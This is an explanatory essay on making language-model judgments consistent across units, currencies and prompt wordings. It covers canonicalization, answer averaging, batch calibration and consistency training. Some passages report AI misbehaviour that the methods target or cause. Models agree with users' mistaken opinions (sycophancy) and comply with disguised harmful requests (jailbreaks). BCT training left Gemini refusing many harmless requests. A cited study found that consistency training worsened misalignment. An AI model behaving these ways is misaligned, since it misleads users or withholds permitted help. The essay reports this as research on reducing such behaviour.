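Suppose a program *c* turns "500,000 US cents", "five thousand US dollars" and "५,००० US dollars" into "5,000 US dollars". This is canonicalization. If *c* produces the same text for every version of a question, then

*c*(*gx*) = *c*(*x*), and therefore *f*(*c*(*gx*)) = *f*(*c*(*x*)).

The model receives the same question whichever version the user typed, so its answer can't depend on the version. Answers may still vary between runs, but that variation doesn't favor any version. If the answer has a unit, the program converts it back to the user's unit, which makes the whole system equivariant.

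Numeral scripts are the safest place to start. Devanagari digits match the digits 0–9 one to one, so a program can replace them without understanding the question. The model then no longer needs the lists of matching digits that Reddy and colleagues put in their prompts. Canonicalization has also worked for risks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, giving both the chance of success and the chance of failure cut the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%.

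The standard form has to be one the model handles well. Mistral Small 4, for example, did much better with standard units than with smaller ones in Atta-Duncan's test. Converting everything to either kind of unit would have made the model equally invariant, but with the smaller units it would have been wrong about 30% of the time.

There may be no single wording that works best for every question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that 54% of the variation in models' scores on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A phrasing that raised the score on one question often lowered it on another.

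### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the program interpreting the question correctly, even when the notation is ambiguous. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a toolkit for altering text, includes a converter that turns "100 pounds" into "1600 ounces". Such a converter must distinguish pounds of weight from pounds of money. If it picks the wrong meaning, the model receives a clear question about the wrong thing, with no sign that the original was ambiguous. A language model might interpret the context better, but its rewriting could also vary with the format.

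Contextual conversions need a fact from outside the question. At 90 rupees to the dollar, the shopkeeper's 450,000 rupees become 5,000 dollars, but at 95 they become about 4,737. Two users who ask about the same loan on different days could therefore get different verdicts. The software should fix the rate and its date, and show both to the user.

Canonicalization can also remove information the judgment needs, such as a hint about how precise a measurement is, or the currency in which the borrower must repay. A developer could keep the original amount next to the converted one, but then the prompts would differ again and invariance would no longer be guaranteed. A better solution is to state the relevant fact in words, such as "repayable in rupees" or "measured to the nearest 10 centimetres", in every version for which it is true.

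### Averaging over the versions

Another approach is to ask the model every version and average the answers. If *f* gives the probability of a verdict and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ produce the *n* versions in the orbit, the average is

*F*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*g*ᵢ*x*).

Averaging a model's answers over *n* equivalent versions of an input gives the same result whichever version the user typed, because starting from a different version changes only the order of the terms. For example, if a model gives a loan a 40% chance of being too risky when the amount is in dollars, 45% in cents and 65% in rupees, the average is 50% whichever unit the applicant used. This works only if the software generates the same set of versions from each starting version. It also takes *n* times as much computation, and the average is still biased if most of the versions skew the model's answer in the same direction.

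*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging with other remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It varied capital letters, spacing, punctuation and answer labels, and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. Averaging probabilities over several formats significantly reduced the spread in four of eight small models, but it also lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could drag the average down. *Mind Your Format* (2024) likewise found that small ensembles could do worse when they included a poor format.

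A majority vote is less sensitive to one bad format and needs only the final answers. On ten of the tasks, voting reduced GPT-4.1's spread from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, with accuracy almost unchanged. Varying the number format instead of the wording may not improve the vote much. Atta-Duncan found that votes across number formats were no more reliable than votes across paraphrases, although both were nearly always right.

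Seleznyov and colleagues had more success with batch calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities after it has answered. The method averages each possible answer's log-probability over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. This raised average accuracy in all eight small models and significantly reduced the spread in six, with almost no extra computation.

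But batch calibration assumes that the possible answers are about equally common, and its performance fell more than that of the other methods when 90% of the questions had the same answer. This could be a problem for loan applications, most of which may be sound. If a model gives nearly all of them about a 10% chance of being too risky, calibration would reject one with a 15% chance simply because that is above average.

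### Averaging the ratings of AI judges

Many developers use language models to grade the output of other models. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 12 datasets, using the original grading instructions and four paraphrases. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

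Repeating the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, individual models' kappas average about 0.40, although the paper's headline figure is 0.24. Ten people who graded answers under the same variations reached 0.80.

The researchers then combined the ratings from the five prompts. When they accepted a rating only if more than half of the prompts produced it, correlations with human ratings were 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a simple average. However, about 41% of cases on multi-point scales had no majority rating. When the researchers used the average for those cases, the combined method beat simple averaging on only one of three datasets. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from leaving out difficult cases. The study also didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so repetition alone might explain part of the benefit.

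To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first rating would match the majority, and ran the other prompts only when it might not. They report that this cut the average number of calls from 5 to 1.99. Their calculation assumes that 69% of all cases need only one call, but 69% is the share of *stable* cases that the classifier recognised. If only 44% of first ratings match the majority, as the paper reports, the average is closer to three calls. Skipping calls also gives up exact invariance, because the classifier may stop after one version of a question and continue after another.

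### Tools and second looks

A model can also call a program to do the conversion, as the Time Agent does, with 95% accuracy on dates. *NUMCoT* (2024) tried a simpler method, adding the necessary conversion factors to the prompt. Both methods can prevent conversion errors, but the model still reads the original format, so a model that judges rupee loans harshly might still do so after converting the amounts correctly.

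*DeFrame* tries to correct the judgment itself. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, designed a sequence of four calls to the model, with no training:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite emphasis. For example, "men are more rational than women" becomes "women are more emotional than men".
3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for a fair and consistent answer.
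4. It revises its first answer in line with the guideline.

The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion weights on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. They measured framing disparity, which is a model's bias score on positively worded questions minus its score on negatively worded ones. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. Across the eight models, DeFrame reduced the average size of the disparity by 92% and the average bias by 93%.

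Considering the other version seems to matter, though not in every case. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its answer without considering the other version, the disability disparity fell from 12.3 to 2.1, but the gender disparity rose from 3.9 to 5.1. The full method reduced them to 0.2 and 2.5. On a second test, which measured harmful responses to open-ended questions, the disparity fell only from 3.1 to 1.7.

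The researchers used only BBQ questions that lack the information needed to choose between two people, so the right answer was always "Unknown". A model that answered "Unknown" to everything would have shown no bias and no framing disparity, so the test can't distinguish a model that has become more consistent from one that has become more reluctant to choose.

### A loss that penalises inconsistency

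Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. To make a model more consistent, a developer can add a term that grows when its answers to equivalent prompts differ. For *K* versions of a question with the right answer *y*, one such loss is

*L* = −(1/*K*) Σ log *P*ₖ(*y*) + *λ* · (1/*K*) Σ KL(*P*ₖ ‖ *M*).

*P*ₖ is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers for version *k*, and *M* is the average of these sets. The first term rewards correct answers. The second, weighted by *λ*, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each version's probabilities are from *M*. It is zero when the model gives the same probabilities for every version.

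Without the first term, the easiest solution is for the model to ignore the question. Suppose two models rate three loans, one low-risk, one medium-risk and one high-risk. The first model gives "medium" a 98% chance for every loan, whether the amount is in dollars or rupees. The second gives the correct rating a 90% chance in dollars and an 80% chance in rupees, and splits the rest equally between the other two ratings.

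| Model | Accuracy term | Consistency term | Total with *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always "medium" | 3.08 | 0 | 3.08 |
| Usually right, slightly inconsistent | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The useless model scores best on consistency alone. Adding the accuracy term reverses the result by a wide margin, but that term needs a right answer, and many judgments have no known right answer. Developers can instead use people's verdicts, the model's own answer to one trusted version, or its majority answer across versions, but each of these can carry a bias into the trained model.

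### Training with known answers

The simplest method, data augmentation, uses only the accuracy term. The developer writes each training question in several ways and pairs every version with the same answer. For units, a tool like *NL-Augmenter*'s converter could produce the versions automatically.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared ways of training models to be less sensitive to prompt wording. It tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, training them on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 datasets of unfamiliar tasks. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. With the worst wording, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.210 after training with one prompt template per dataset and 0.363 after training with several. For Qwen3 0.6B, the worst score rose from 0.308 to 0.449. The larger models gained less, and several methods lowered the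 worst score on Llama 3.1 8B. Across the methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40–57% of performance.

The best results usually came from using only one template in each batch, the group of examples that determines a single update to the weights. When a batch mixed templates, different wordings produced opposing updates to 57–64% of the weights, so the updates partly cancelled out. In the earlier thesis, Sadrieh reduced this conflict by averaging, for each weight, only the updates that went in the same direction as the majority. When all of a model's weights were trained, this nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

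Adding a consistency term did not reliably help. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested PPCL, whose loss is much like the one above. On familiar tasks, PPCL made the two Llama models' probabilities more alike across wordings than any other method. On unfamiliar tasks this advantage disappeared, and plain training on varied templates usually did as well or better. Seleznyov and colleagues also found that a consistency term gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than augmentation alone.

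Their results for augmentation were also less encouraging, as it raised accuracy substantially but significantly reduced the spread in only one of eight models. Seleznyov and colleagues made small changes to punctuation and layout, while Sadrieh and Štefánik made larger changes to wording and structure. The studies also differed in the amount and kind of training, so it is hard to say which result would hold for changes of unit.

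### Training on the model's own answers

Google DeepMind's *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two kinds of consistency training, a method that needs no answer key. The researchers tried to stop models from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions (sycophancy) and from complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). They paired each clean prompt with a wrapped version that added a misleading hint or disguise.

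In the first, called bias-augmented consistency training or BCT, the original model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes it more likely to give the same answer to the wrapped one. As *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes it, the loss is

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*y*₀ | *x*),

where *y*₀ is the answer to the clean prompt and the sum runs over the other versions *x*. Because *y*₀ differs from question to question, the model can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

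The second, activation consistency training (ACT), compares the model's internal states instead of its answers. It penalises the squared distance between the states for the wrapped and clean prompts, at the final tokens that the two prompts share.

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT). Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. On one set of disguised requests, BCT reduced the share of successful attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT.

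To apply BCT to currencies, a developer would have to choose which version to trust, and that choice is less obvious between dollars and rupees than between prompts with and without a misleading hint. Dollars would be a sensible reference for recalling GDP, because models tend to know GDP figures best in dollars. For a judgment about an Indian loan, using dollars as the reference could spread a mistake in the dollar answer to every currency. Irpan and colleagues acknowledged a similar danger, that training could make a model "consistently *unsafe*", and kept only examples in which the original model had refused the clean version. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also cites a 2026 study in which consistency training worsened existing misalignment.

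*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model towards its own majority answer. The model answers each question in 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half of the answers agree, training pushes the model to give that answer for every wording. A second term in the training objective moves the probabilities for wordings where the model disagreed with the majority or was less confident towards the average of the most confident wordings in the majority. If there is no majority, training skips the question.

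Across 11 datasets, the method raised Qwen2.5 3B's average agreement between wordings from 66.9% to 78.5% and its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, from 47.5 to 56.5. Most of the benefit came from the vote, since training on the majority answer alone improved agreement by just as much and F1 by nearly as much.

The majority answer can be wrong, however. On a dataset about word meanings, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0, so the model became more consistent but less accurate. The result of a vote also depends on which versions are included. If four of the five versions of a loan use dollars or cents, the majority answer will usually reflect how the model judges loans in dollars.

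### New restatements and real differences

A model trained on metres and centimetres might still be inconsistent with feet. Hejabi and colleagues ran the closest test of this for wording. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on some prompt formats from four datasets and tested it on five others, and both accuracy and agreement generally improved. Agreement also rose in 64 of 80 pairs in which the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. All the prompts were templates for English classification tasks, so the results don't show that training on paraphrases would help with currencies.

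Other tests of transfer were weaker or less successful. When Seleznyov and colleagues trained on some combinations of punctuation and layout and tested on new ones, the results barely changed, but the training had done little to improve consistency. Training on a different set of tasks reduced accuracy below that of models given only two examples in the prompt. Irpan and colleagues tested both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, but their reported success rates combine the two.

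Training could also make a model ignore differences that matter. Irpan and colleagues tested this with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After ACT, Gemini answered 88.3% of them, about as many as before training. After BCT, it answered only 75.5%, so BCT had made it too cautious. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training would help.

Hejabi and colleagues looked for the same problem inside the model. On a dataset that asks whether one sentence implies another, the model's internal states for questions with the same answer moved closer together, while the average states for different answers moved slightly further apart. This suggests that the model still distinguished between the answers. Neither study changed a quantity to see whether the answer changed too. A lender would want to know this if, for example, the sum rose from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars.

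### Training on numbers and changing their tokens

Some training has used numbers and units, but to improve knowledge or calculation, not to make judgments consistent across units. *Masked Measurement Prediction* (2021) trained models to predict missing numbers and units in 919,237 Wikipedia sentences. This may teach a model which units people normally use for a given thing, but it does not reward giving the same answer when the units change. Yuchi and colleagues' training helped small models compare numbers in mixed notation. In the CivilTime-Bench results, training on computer-generated questions carried over poorly to realistic ones, and training on automatically converted units may have the same problem.

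Developers can also change how a model receives digits, for instance by grouping them from the right, which helped Llama 3.1 8B with long sums. Or they can mark each digit's position within its number, which helps the model match units with units and tens with tens when it adds. Atta-Duncan cites research by Sean McLeish and colleagues in which such markers improved arithmetic. Using one token per digit is simpler, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does this, still had trouble with unfamiliar scripts.

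Better tokens should reduce misreading and miscalculation, but they can't supply an exchange rate or ensure that a model judges a rupee loan the same way as an equivalent dollar loan. For exact conversions, developers can already get consistent judgments by converting prompts to a standard form before the model sees them. A model that has to handle prompts as users type them would need training on pairs of judgments that differ only in their units.
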